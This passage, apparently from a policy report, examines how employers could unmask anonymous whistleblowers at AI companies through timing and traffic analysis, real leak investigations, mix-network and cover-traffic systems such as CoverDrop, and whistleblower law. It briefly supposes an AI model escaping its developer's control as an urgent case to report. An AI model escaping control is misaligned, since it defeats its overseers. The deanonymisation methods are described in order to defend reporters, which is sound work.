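| Observer looks for something rare, so only 3% fit | 6 | 0.2 | Below 0.01 |

Colleagues tend to keep similar hours, take the same holidays and live in the same time zone. If a reporter always connects on weekday evenings, much the same people will be free each time, so an observer learns little from the second and third connections. But shared habits can also help the observer narrow the list of suspects faster. People who are free in the afternoon may seldom be awake at three in the morning, so a message at each of those times could leave fewer than 18 suspects besides the reporter.

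The result depends even more on what the observer counts as a fit. Feigenbaum and Ford's example relied on people going offline. Many phones and laptops now stay connected all day, so a list of everyone who was online would rule out almost nobody. Far fewer people use Tor. In the earlier example, 12 of 400 employees (3%) used it on the evening of the report, so an observer can narrow a whole company to a short list from a single occasion.

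### When the records are incomplete

Strict intersection is unreliable when the records have gaps, because a single missed connection permanently removes the real reporter from the list of suspects. If the observer's records miss the reporter's connection for one submission in ten, there is a 27% chance that the observer will have wrongly cleared the reporter after three submissions. About five innocent people would still be on the list, and one of them might be blamed.

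A statistical disclosure attack scores people instead of ruling them out, so someone who fits nine occasions out of ten remains a strong suspect. Danezis proposed the method in 2003, and *Meet the Family of Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (2019) cites many later refinements.

In the example, suppose the reporter fits 90% of occasions and each innocent person fits 30%. Each occasion that someone fits then triples the odds that they are the reporter. Someone who fits three out of three has about a 12% chance of being the reporter, and someone who fits five out of five has a 55% chance. An observer with imperfect records can still identify the reporter, but needs more visits to do so.

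Periods of silence also give something away. Wolinsky and colleagues imagine two people, either of whom might own a pseudonym. During one period nothing appears under it, although one of the two was online and the other was not. The silence makes it a little less likely that the person who was online is the owner, since they could have posted and did not. If the owner posts nothing in a share *q* of the periods when they are online, the probability that this person is the owner after *k* such silences is

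*q*ᵏ / (1 + *q*ᵏ)

For a blogger who posts half the time, five silences reduce the probability from 50% to 3%. For someone who writes to a reporting channel on one day in a hundred, five silent days only reduce it to about 49%. Silence is therefore a much smaller problem for a reporter than for a blogger.

Wolinsky and colleagues measure anonymity in two ways. The first counts everyone who could have sent all the messages, any of whom could plausibly deny being the author. The second, stricter measure counts only people whose records are identical, so no scoring method could tell them apart. The researchers suggest that a large group of the first kind may help someone in court, but admit that it offers less protection where people are not presumed innocent.

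An employer doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to move someone off a project, and a list of five names may be enough to harm all five. Wolinsky and colleagues wanted every group of users who can't be told apart to be large, including groups without the real author, because chance could make an innocent person look like the most likely suspect.

### The Harvard bomb threat

At about 8:30 on the morning of 16 December 2013, Harvard's police, two university officials and the president of the student newspaper received identical emails about bombs in four campus buildings. The university evacuated the buildings, and officers searched for hours but found nothing. Prosecutors charged a 21-year-old student, then asked the court to defer the case for 18 months while he completed a supervised programme, according to *Harvard Student Charged With Making Hoax Bomb Threat*, from the U.S. Attorney's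 Office for Massachusetts.

The prosecutors' announcement does not explain how investigators found him. In *Tor User Identified by FBI* (Schneier, 2013), the security writer Bruce Schneier inferred from the criminal complaint that the FBI had obtained a list of people who had used Tor on Harvard's network, then gone through them one by one. He stresses that the investigators used ordinary police methods without breaking Tor, and that the student confessed.

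Feigenbaum and Ford treat the Harvard case as an intersection of two groups: people using Tor at the relevant time and people using the university's network. Perry's threat model for Tor describes a single user in that overlap, while Schneier's reading suggests there were several.

One occasion was enough because investigators knew the time of the emails, very few people on campus were using Tor, and the student had connected through a network run by the institution he was threatening. A reporter who uses Tor on the office network is in much the same position if the employer learns when the report arrived. If the reporter connects from elsewhere, the office logs will have no record of the connection.

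### Jeremy Hammond's hours online

The hacker Jeremy Hammond, who later pleaded guilty to breaking into the computers of the intelligence company Stratfor, used Tor and several false names. FBI agent Milan Patel's *Sealed Complaint* of March 2012 describes how investigators compared Hammond's movements with the activity under one of his online identities.

Agents already suspected Hammond because of details he had shared during months of chats with another hacker, who became an FBI informant. He had mentioned being held during the 2004 Republican convention, serving time in a federal prison and eating discarded food. Agents checked these details against police records and earlier investigations, and the matches pointed to him.

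From 28 February, agents watched his home in Chicago. On 1 March they began recording which addresses his wireless router exchanged traffic with, under a court order that did not cover the content. That day Hammond left at 5:03 p.m. Almost immediately, the informant told the FBI that the identity had gone offline, and Tor traffic from the house stopped at about the same time. Hammond returned at 6:23 p.m. Tor traffic resumed about a minute later, and the identity came back online.

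Other comparisons were less clear. During a 12-minute absence on 2 March, Tor traffic fell but did not stop, which Patel attributed to Hammond leaving his connections open. On the evening of 3 March, his laptop's traffic stopped 27 minutes before agents saw him leave. When he first went out, on 29 February, the informant was offline too and could not say whether the identity had disappeared.

Together, these comparisons are strong evidence, because few people would leave and return within minutes of the same changes several times in five days. But they confirmed a suspect investigators had already found by other means. The investigators also had live information about when the identity was online, which someone using a web form does not reveal. This may be the case Perry described as the only known fine-grained traffic analysis of a Tor user, although Patel's complaint compares hours online,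 not the timing of individual messages.

### Reality Winner and the six people who printed a report

Investigators did not need network traffic or a submission time to identify Reality Winner, a government contractor in Georgia. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), Winner printed a classified intelligence report on about 9 May 2017 and mailed it to a news outlet a few days later. On 30 May the outlet gave a copy to the agency that had written the report.

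Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the pages and carried them out by hand. The agency checked who had accessed the report and found that six people had printed it. It then examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. On 3 June, four days after the outlet's first contact, Winner admitted to an FBI agent that she had sent the report.

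The emails were unrelated to the leak. *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, from BuzzFeed News, reports that they were a request for a podcast transcript and what appeared to be an automatic confirmation. If one of the other five had requested the transcript instead, the same reasoning would have implicated an innocent person.

Tor would not have changed the list of six. The source's anonymity depended more on how the outlet handled the document, because the agency learned from the copy to look for people who had printed it. In both this case and the Harvard case, a short list led to an interview, which led to an admission. A staff member who reports can therefore be in serious trouble even if an observer doesn't narrow the group to one person.

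### What AI companies reportedly do

AI companies also investigate leaks, but little is public about how they do it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by the news site The Information, based on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, its security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and staff messages. The model then identifies files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether the company has caught anyone this way.

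If the account is right, the method resembles the search for people who had handled Winner's document. It starts from what a leaker disclosed and works back to the people who knew it, whatever channel the leaker used. AIWI warns insiders about this in its security guide with the phrase "facts are their signature", and adds that employers may have logs of opened files, printed pages and connected USB drives.

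OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how serious the consequences of an investigation can be, but reveals little about investigative methods. The company said its investigation had "confirmed" that the three handled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to the CBS News article *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

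The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

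Neither news story describes an anonymous report, the use of Tor or a comparison of submission times. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage others from speaking freely. Colleagues who share that fear may be more likely to look for an anonymous channel, and will want to know what their employer could learn about their use of it.

### How an observer would learn the time

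In the simplest case, a company runs its own reporting line, and the staff who handle reports will normally see when each one arrived and when the reporter answered their questions. OpenAI promises that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but it is unclear whether this covers submission times. If the company can see five dated messages from one reporter, it can compare each of them with staff activity at the time.

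When a report goes to a regulator, the company may learn of it only from the regulator's letter. The company can then infer, at best, that the report was sent after the newest document in it was created and before the letter went out. A range of two days is narrow enough to rule some people out, but over three months nearly every employee will have had time to send a report.

A letter also shows only one report, even if the reporter has visited the channel many times. Only an observer with the channel's logs or a view of its traffic can count the visits. A regulator's channel is therefore much safer than the company's own line against an employer's intersection attack, even if both run the same software.

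Publication can reveal the submission time more precisely. The observer in the blog examples read the date and time at the top of each post. The date of a news story is weaker evidence, because journalists have to check the material and the story usually appears some time after the source made contact. But a journalist's questions to the company can reveal that a source exists before anything is published, as happened with Winner. California's attorney general will publish yearly totals, which would show only the year of a report.

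The content of a letter or story may reveal more about its source than its date does. If a regulator waits three months and then quotes a draft that nine people opened, the delay hides the submission time, but the employer can still narrow its search to those nine people. The regulator could protect the reporter better by requesting a whole category of documents from the company, so that the request does not single out one draft.

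### What recipients gain by keeping only the date

A recipient can limit what others learn by recording less. Wolinsky and colleagues designed Buddies, a messaging system that can publish a user's messages at fixed intervals. If the interval is a day, an observer cannot tell the author from anyone else who connected that day, even if most people connected only briefly and at different hours.

A reporting channel that stores only the date of each message would get part of this benefit. In the example with 200 possible reporters, using dates instead of exact times raised the number of people other than the reporter who still matched after three occasions from 5 to 102. The true gain depends on how many more people match a given day than a given minute.

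The follow-up deadlines described earlier run in days or months, so a recipient needs only dates to prove that it met them. The channel's operators may still want logs with precise times to defend the server against attacks, but they could keep these apart from the case files and delete them after a short time.

Recording only the date of a report helps less if the observer is looking for something rare, such as Tor use. Suppose that, of 400 employees, twelve used Tor on the evening of a report and twenty used it at some point that day. Hiding the hour would lengthen the list of possible senders only from twelve to twenty. The recipient also cannot remove records that its hosting company or an internet provider has already made.

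The recipient can also wait before acting, so that nobody outside can tell when the report came in. However, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues recommend cutting the time between a leak and its publication to zero if possible. In their model, a journalist who checks the facts with the employer gives the employer a chance to block the story, and a long wait gives it more time to do so. A regulator is harder to silence than a journalist, but a company could use the delay to delete evidence if it suspected that someone had reported it.

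How long a regulator can wait before contacting the company depends on the danger. If the report concerns a safety test that the company misdescribed last year, waiting a few weeks may protect the reporter a great deal while making little difference to the public. If it concerns a model that is about to escape its developer's control, the regulator may have to contact the company the same day, and the company will then know almost exactly when the report was sent. The reporter is often best placed to judge how urgent the danger is and how many colleagues have the same information, so a channel could ask about both before its staff contact the company.

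## Whether delay and cover traffic can break the match, and at what cost

Even if the recipient keeps only the dates of messages, someone who records traffic at both ends can see an upload leave the reporter and reach the channel within seconds. To hide this, the channel has to delay messages so that the times at the two ends differ, or add cover traffic so that many people appear to be sending at once.

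### Padding inside Tor

The light padding between Tor users and their guards blurs the flow records that routers keep. Many routers close a record after about 15 seconds of inactivity and open a new one at the next packet, so without padding the records would show when each burst of activity began and ended. The padding that disguises the use of onion services covers only the set-up of a connection. To hide a 40 MB upload with padding, other users would have to send about 40 MB of dummy data too.

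In November 2025 the Tor Project announced Counter Galois Onion, a new relay encryption method meant to stop tagging attacks. Under the older method, a hostile relay at one end of a circuit could alter a cell in a way that a partner at the other end would recognise, so the two could be sure of a match without comparing times. Under the new method, altering a cell garbles it and everything that follows on the circuit. This makes tagging harder for relay operators, but it doesn't stop an observer who only records times and volumes, because that observer doesn't alter cells.

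Stronger padding adds a lot of data and can slow transfers. Seo and colleagues measured several defences during 30 minutes of web browsing. ScrambleSuit and obfs4, which disguise the traffic between a user and the first relay, increased the amount of data by about 250%. FRONT, which scatters dummy packets over the start of each page load, increased it by more than 350%. The slowest setting of obfs4 increased transfer times by about 1,000%. Volunteers pay for Tor's bandwidth, so the network could not easily carry this much extra data for every user.

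Those defences also leave the traffic between the last relay and the server unchanged. MUFFLER, which Seo and colleagues propose, alters that traffic. It runs on both the last relay and the server, and opens a changing set of connections between them. It can shuffle several visitors' traffic among these connections or spread one visitor's traffic over many, so an observer who examines them one by one no longer finds one that resembles the reporter's. In the researchers' tests, matching programs recognised only 1% of genuine pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is no better than guessing. MUFFLER adds no padding or deliberate delay, and it increased bandwidth use by only 2.17%.

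A quiet reporting site would probably gain less from MUFFLER, because when only one person is sending a file, there is no other traffic to mix with it. An observer who added up all the connections between the relay and the server could still see about 40 MB arrive in 43 seconds. Whoever runs the channel would also have to find relay operators willing to run the software. An onion service can choose its own guards, so a regulator could arrange this with a few trusted operators without waiting for the rest of Tor to adopt it.

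### Adding a VPN

A reporter can follow Mossbrucker's advice to combine Tor with a VPN on their own. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a company's server, which passes it on. If the reporter connects to the VPN before opening Tor Browser, the connection visible to the office network or internet provider goes to the VPN company instead of a Tor relay. The guard receives the VPN server's address instead of the reporter's.

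The Harvard and Boystown cases show why connecting to Tor through a VPN might help. Harvard's logs would not have listed the student as a Tor user if he had used one. In the Boystown case, the Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica to list the customers connected to one guard. The list would have omitted any customer using a VPN, and the police would have needed the VPN company's records as well. The gain depends on how common VPNs are. If twelve of 400 employees use Tor on a given evening but sixty use a commercial VPN, the reporter is better hidden among the sixty.

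The argument against using a VPN to reach Tor is that the VPN company takes the internet provider's place. It knows the customer's address, sees the connection to Tor and may hold payment details. It may promise to keep no logs, but the customer can't check. If the VPN connection drops, some software continues over the ordinary connection, which exposes the use of Tor. A Tor bridge also hides the use of Tor from the local network and needs no customer account, although the bridge's operator still sees the reporter's address.

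A VPN also barely changes the timing of traffic, because it forwards packets immediately. In the earlier example, the office log would show 40 MB going to a VPN server starting at 21:14:06, three seconds before the report began to arrive. A VPN therefore helps against someone looking for Tor users but offers little protection from someone who can compare traffic at both ends.

### How a mix network uses delay

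Nym, which sells a VPN, also offers a slower mode that sends traffic through a mix network. In the simplest design, each server, called a mix, waits until it has a batch of equal-sized messages, say 100. It removes a layer of encryption from each, so that they look different from when they arrived, and sends them out in random order. An observer sees 100 messages go in and 100 come out but cannot match the outgoing messages to the incoming ones.

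The longer a mix holds messages, the more messages each one is hidden among. Eskandarian and colleagues give the example of a network that carries 1,000 messages an hour. To hide each message among 1,000, the mix has to hold them for an hour.

Loopix, a 2017 design on which Nym builds, delays each message individually instead of sending messages in batches. The sender's software picks a separate random delay for each mix along the route, usually short but occasionally long. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so the time a message has already waited doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay. If a mix holds two messages and one leaves, each is equally likely to be the one that left, regardless of which arrived first.

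Users of Loopix also send messages at random times, whether or not they have anything to say. At each of these times, the software sends a real message if one is waiting and a dummy if not. Some dummies travel in a loop back to their sender, and if they fail to return, the sender can tell that someone is interfering with the network. This design adds a steady stream of dummy traffic and limits how fast users can send real messages, since each message must wait for the next sending time.

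Long transfers are harder to hide than single messages, because thousands of packets with the same source and destination can form a pattern even if each one is untraceable. In *MixMatch* (2024), Oldenburg and other researchers trained programs to match traffic entering and leaving Nym, a mix network, with some success. A mix network therefore hides a few paragraphs of text better than a folder of documents.

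### The anonymity trilemma

Designers have long suspected that no system could be fast, economical and strongly anonymous at once. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymity Trilemma*, proved it for a broad class of systems. By strong anonymity they mean that an observer who watches the entire network can do almost no better than guess who sent a message. They divide time into rounds and show that strong anonymity is impossible if

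2 × *β* × *ℓ* < 1 − *ε*

where *β* is the share of users who send a dummy message in each round, *ℓ* is the largest number of rounds a message can spend in the network, and *ε* is a very small number. If 1% of users send a dummy in each round, some messages must be able to stay for about 50 rounds. If everyone sends one in every round, a single round is long enough.

Tor adds little delay and few dummy messages, so it falls in the region where strong anonymity is impossible. Loopix can avoid that region with suitable settings. If the observer also controls *c* of the servers on the route, the rounds spent at those servers add no protection, so *ℓ* − *c* replaces *ℓ* in the formula. The formula gives only a minimum requirement, so a system that meets it may still be weak for other reasons. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) later examined systems whose users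 coordinate to protect one another, and concluded that coordination is not enough to escape the limit.

Anonymity also depends on how many people are sending messages. Purdue University's web page about the research, *Anonymity Trilemma*, compares a system that receives a million messages in a millisecond with one that receives a few per second. The first can provide a high degree of anonymity with a delay of one millisecond, while the second will struggle to do so even with a delay of one second. A reporting channel has far less traffic than either. If it received two messages a day and sent no dummy messages, a mix would need 50 days to collect a batch of 100.

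An employer sees much less than the observer in the proof, so a channel could fall short of strong anonymity and still protect its users from an employer. But unless those users are willing to wait weeks, the channel needs messages from people who have nothing to report. AdLeaks, Express and CoverDrop each try to find such people.

### AdLeaks and the readers of ordinary websites

*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) proposed hiding whistleblowers among people who see online ads. Websites would carry ads from a network called AdLeaks. A script in each ad would encrypt a zero in the reader's browser and send it to AdLeaks. A whistleblower's modified browser would instead send an encrypted piece of a document. The two look the same to anyone without the key, so even an observer who saw all internet traffic could not tell the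 whistleblower from other readers.

AdLeaks would receive far too many encrypted zeros to decrypt them one at a time. Roth and colleagues therefore chose a form of encryption that lets the servers combine messages without opening them:

*E*(*a*) × *E*(*b*) = *E*(*a* + *b*)

Multiplying the encrypted versions of two numbers gives the encrypted version of their sum. If the servers multiply thousands of encrypted zeros and one piece of a document, the product decrypts to that piece. If two pieces land in the same product, the servers lose both. With *m* products per second and *k* document pieces among them, the chance that a given piece survives is

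(1 − 1/*m*)ᵏ⁻¹

With 768 products and 82 pieces, this is about 90%. The whistleblower's software makes up for the losses by sending extra pieces, coded so that almost any large enough set of them can rebuild the file.

Roth and colleagues estimated that servers for 138 million American internet users would cost $579 a day, and that each reader would send an extra 220 KB a day. The main drawback for the whistleblower is delay, since a 2 MB file takes about three weeks to send at 50 transmissions a day. The researchers chose that size because about 70% of the disclosures they found in WikiLeaks archives were smaller.

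The weakest point of AdLeaks is its modified browser, since downloading it would expose the whistleblower. Roth and colleagues suggested putting the browser on the free discs that came with magazines, or hiding fragments of it in the ads for readers to reassemble, but they conceded that anyone could study the software and learn to block the ads. AdLeaks also carries messages in one direction only, so a regulator could not use it to ask the whistleblower a question. The cover traffic works because readers don't have to opt in, but a public authority would find it hard to justify using people's browsers without asking them.

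### Express and its two servers

With Express, visitors to a participating news site can agree to let a script in the page send dummy messages in the background. Eskandarian and colleagues designed the system so that no single organisation can tell whether a message is a dummy or which journalist will receive it.

Two organisations each run a server, and each server holds half of a table of mailboxes. One half looks like random numbers, but adding the two together gives the contents. To put a message *m* into mailbox number *t*, the sender's software makes two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, such that

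*aᵢ* + *bᵢ* = *m* if *i* = *t*, and 0 for every other mailbox

Each server receives one compressed list and adds it to its half of the table. Every entry on both servers changes, so neither operator can see where the message went. The mailbox's owner collects both halves and adds them up. Dummy messages go to a mailbox that nobody can open.

The protection fails if the two operators pool their records or a court can compel both to hand them over. Eskandarian and colleagues imagined the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* each running one server. For AI staff, a regulator and a charity in different countries might be a better pair, because one government could not easily order both to cooperate.

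The measured overhead is low. Sending a message took 20 milliseconds of computing, or 51 in a browser, and added about 5 KB of data to the message. The script would add less than 1.5% to the size of the news home pages the researchers measured, and renting the two servers cost about $25 a day. Delivering a 1 KB message took 0.2 seconds with 10,000 mailboxes and 15 seconds with a million. The researchers tested messages of up to 32 KB, large enough for the 25 KB complaint that a whistleblower sent to the US intelligence community's inspector general in 2019.

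Express is fast because it hides where a message goes but not when it was sent. An observer can still see that someone sent something at 21:14, and the sender's safety depends on how many other people sent something at the same time. Express also doesn't hide who reads which mailbox, so owners have to check at regular times whether or not they expect a message. That is easy for a regulator's staff but would be a burden for a reporter waiting for a reply, who would have to keep checking on schedule for months. The reporter also needs the address of the right mailbox, which Eskandarian and colleagues suggest journalists could print on business cards.

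### CoverDrop in the Guardian's app

CoverDrop is the only one of the three systems that a large news organisation is known to have deployed. The Guardian added it to its mobile app in April 2025 and, according to the University of Cambridge, launched it publicly on 9 June as Secure Messaging.

In the system Hugenroth and colleagues describe, the app compresses a real message and pads it to 512 bytes, enough for roughly 800 characters. It encrypts the message for the chosen journalist, then again for the CoverNode, a mix at the newspaper. The message then waits in a queue on the phone. Each time the user leaves the app, the app picks a random delay, ten minutes on average, and then sends the first two messages in the queue. Every copy of the app does this, and if the user has written nothing, both messages are dummies.

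The CoverNode removes the outer encryption, discards the dummies and publishes the real messages in random order, adding new dummies to bring each batch to a fixed size. In Hugenroth and colleagues' example settings, it publishes 500 messages once it has received at least 100,000 and an hour has passed. Journalists' computers download every batch and try to decrypt every message, but succeed only with those meant for them. The CoverNode also adds a new layer of encryption to the real messages before publishing them. Without it, an attacker could flood the CoverNode with messages, recognise them all in the batch and conclude that the one left over came from the target.

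The 2022 design by Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues had each phone send data at fixed intervals. That schedule was unreliable because phone operating systems restrict what apps do in the background, and it would also have kept sources waiting. Sending after each use of the app instead reveals when someone has been reading the Guardian, but an observer could already see that from the app's ordinary traffic.

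The protection extends to the phone, because every copy of the app creates an encrypted file of the same size. A person who seizes the phone once therefore cannot tell whether its owner has ever written to a journalist. Someone who secretly copied the file twice could compare the copies and might notice a change. The designers assume that users would know if someone had taken their phone.

### What a year of use has shown

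*Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the app had a million daily users. If each opens it twice a day, the CoverNode receives about 167,000 messages an hour. Hugenroth and colleagues expected 50 to 100 real messages an hour in their illustration, which assumed up to five times as many daily users.

Luke Hoyland, who leads the Guardian's team of developers for investigations, told Tobitt that the tips were "orders of magnitude better" than those from other platforms and had led to front-page stories. He thought the system had reached people who found the most secure alternatives intimidating. The Guardian would not give examples, because they might help identify a source. Hoyland's account is good evidence that sources will use such a system, but much weaker evidence that it has kept them anonymous, since an employer who had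 found a source might never reveal how. The security firm 7ASecurity (2024) audited CoverDrop before the launch, with funding from the Open Technology Fund.

By March 2026 no other newsroom was believed to have adopted the software, although it is free and several had copied the code. Hoyland would welcome other newsrooms using it, because each new app would add more people who provide cover traffic.

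CoverDrop's main weakness is that sources have to trust the newspaper. A SecureDrop server never receives a source's IP address, but CoverDrop connects directly to the newspaper's systems without Tor. Whoever holds the CoverNode's keys could separate the real messages from the dummies and see which addresses they came from. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend blocking connections from Tor to make it harder for an attacker to flood the system. The 2022 design ran the CoverNode inside a protected part of the processor, meant to keep its contents secret even from someone who had seized the server. In June 2025 the Guardian's version did not yet have this protection, but its developers planned to add it. They also mention a future design in which messages would pass through the servers of several news organisations.

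Sources can also weaken their own cover by downloading the Guardian's app just to contact the newspaper, which Hoyland thinks quite a lot of people do. An observer who records an employee's traffic could notice that the app first appeared on the phone two days after a disputed safety test. The app would attract no attention if the employee had used it to read the Guardian for years.

### A crowd for an AI regulator

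Few people would keep a regulator's app on their phones, so a regulator would probably have to rely on another app's users for cover traffic. AI developers' own apps have far more users than the Guardian's, but a developer that controlled the software could undermine the protection. A government app for taxes or health records might have millions of users too, but the same state would then have both the reporter's IP address and the report, which is a problem if it also investigates leaks.

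A newspaper could instead add the regulator to the list of recipients in its app. With CoverDrop's two layers of encryption, the newspaper could find out which address a message came from, but only the regulator could read it, without learning the address. To link the message to the address, the two organisations would have to cooperate or receive orders from the same court. However, a newspaper may not want to work for a government agency, and a regulator may not want to depend on a newspaper that reports on it.

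The number of the reporter's colleagues who use the app matters more than its million readers. Suppose 400 people had access to the documents and 40 of them use the app. If an observer learns that the report came through the app, the anonymity set is those 40 people.

A much smaller crowd could protect the reporter better if it contained the right people. If all 400 employees had an app that sent two 800-byte messages a day, they would send 640 KB a day in total, less than one photograph from a modern phone, and none of them would stand out by sending a message. Getting them all to install it would be the hard part. Those who volunteered would look like people with something to report, and if the employer installed it for everyone, the employer would control it. An app that staff at many developers wanted for another reason, such as news about AI research or a professional association's services,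 would avoid both problems. Its users would also have to keep it for months, because an intersection attack gets easier as people drop out.

### Documents and urgent warnings

None of the three systems suits a large file. The table applies their published settings to a short warning and to the 40 MB report from the earlier example.

| System | A 100-word warning | A 40 MB file |
|---|---|---|
| Onion service over Tor | Seconds | Under a minute |
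| AdLeaks | Hours | More than a year |
| Express | Seconds | 1,250 messages of the largest size tested |
| CoverDrop | About an hour | More than 50 years |

The figure for CoverDrop assumes that the reporter opens the app twice a day. Opening it hundreds of times a day would be quicker but look very odd. Express could carry the file, but a person who sent 1,250 messages would stand out among readers who each sent one or two. Larger messages would help only if everyone else sent larger dummy messages. As Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues explain, CoverDrop keeps its capacity low because ordinary readers bear most of the burden.

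The Guardian therefore uses CoverDrop for first contact. A journalist who needs documents can then ask the source to post paper copies or upload files through SecureDrop. The upload goes over Tor and exposes the same traffic pattern as before, but by then the two have been able to discuss which documents matter and how to send them safely. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of SecureDrop with end-to-end encryption, so that newsrooms can host it in the cloud without letting the hosting company read reports. The encryption does not address the timing of a 40 MB upload.

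A regulator may not need the upload, because unlike a newspaper, it may have the power to demand documents from the company. The staff member then only has to explain which test went wrong and where the results are, which might take three or four messages of 800 characters.

An hour's delay is short compared with the time people usually take to respond. Journalists told Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues that SecureDrop messages took about a day, because staff had to carry them on a USB stick to an offline computer. The AI Office allows itself seven working days to confirm that it has received a report. But if a model were escaping its developer's control, an hour might be too long. A regulator would need a faster route for emergencies like this, even if it protected the reporter less.

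Replies through CoverDrop can take longer to arrive than reports. The app downloads replies at most once every 24 hours, so a question that a regulator sends at noon may not reach the reporter until the next day. Messages disappear after two weeks, so a reporter who logged in once a month to read the updates that SB 53 requires could miss some. A regulator would have to extend that limit or repeat its messages.

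For an urgent report, the regulator would do better to shorten its own response time first. The mix adds perhaps an hour of delay, but a warning that arrives at 11 p.m. waits another ten hours if nobody opens the inbox until 9 a.m.

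## Whether law and trusted intermediaries can make up for weak anonymity

If only two people at a company know about a failed safety test, both will come under suspicion no matter how the report is sent. The choice of channel then matters less to the reporter than what the employer is allowed to do to them and whether a lawyer or a group of colleagues can shield them.

### What the law gives an identified reporter

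Among US laws, California's matters most because most companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in the state. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, even if they are mistaken, to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company.

Many AI dangers break no law, so SB 53 added protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law also helps other employees indirectly. SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee who reports a breach of that ban can rely on section 1102.5. Suppose an engineer who is not a covered employee learns that a model can help build a biological weapon. The engineer might be unprotected if they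 report only the danger. But if the company has published a statement that the model can't do this, the engineer can report the false statement under section 1102.5.

Neither law covers contractors. Amendments to SB 53 removed them from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI notes that AI companies often rely on contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Some of the people best placed to notice a problem may therefore have little protection except anonymity.

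An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to the text on FindLaw, a court can order temporary relief during the case. The judge must consider whether colleagues would be afraid to report without it, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The state's own penalty is much weaker, at most $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold for a large developer, $500 million in annual revenue.

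In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive was due to cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026, according to Pingen. Before then, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people reporting through the AI Office's tool. The Directive bans retaliation against contractors and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, which helps when a channel's anonymity might fail.

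New York's RAISE Act does less for staff who report problems. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the act's main requirements, and none protects whistleblowers. The act also gives individuals no right to sue. Workers in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader than California's because it covers contractors and serious danger to even one person.

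Congress had passed no whistleblower law for AI when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes its own version of the protections.

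Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, without SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that employees could not sign these rights away in a contract. However, the protection for reporting dangers would not cover disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups.

### Employers may still look for the reporter

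None of these laws expressly forbids an employer from trying to find out who reported.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Express ban on trying to identify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | No |
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks and breaches of its transparency rules | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | No, but recipients must keep identities confidential |
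| New York's RAISE Act | No whistleblower protection in Wiley's summary | Not applicable | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees; contractors too in the 2026 amendment | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses, violations of law | No |

A company that searched its own hotline's logs to identify someone who had used it might breach SB 53's duty to let staff report "anonymously". It would be harder to object if the company received a letter from a regulator and checked who had opened the documents quoted in the letter. Companies also keep records of who opens documents to catch people stealing trade secrets.

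The EU Directive goes furthest in protecting the reporter's identity. Without the reporter's consent, people who handle a report must not give unauthorised staff the reporter's name or any information that could be used to deduce it. A manager therefore can't demand the name from the compliance department. But the Directive doesn't expressly ban working it out from other records.

Banking offers a precedent for punishing attempts to identify an anonymous source. In 2018 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a recruit. The bank never found the author. The regulators relied on rules that require senior bankers to act with due skill and care, but executives at AI developers have no equivalent rules.

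A law for AI companies could ban such searches directly, but it would need an exception for genuine security investigations. A company that discovers a leak often can't tell at first whether an employee has warned a regulator or sold secrets to a competitor.

A search for the reporter can also lead to the wrong person, as the false matches in traffic analysis show. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has made a report, so it can protect a colleague who reported nothing. SB 53's new section lacks that wording, so a colleague wrongly blamed for reporting a danger that broke no law would have less certain protection than the real reporter.

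### Why retaliation is hard to prove

The burden of proof in SB 53 favours employees who sue over a dismissal. The employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

But the first step is harder for someone who reported anonymously, because a company can't have punished them for a report unless it knew or suspected they had sent it. Managers can say they had no idea who sent it, and the better the channel hid the sender, the more believable this is.

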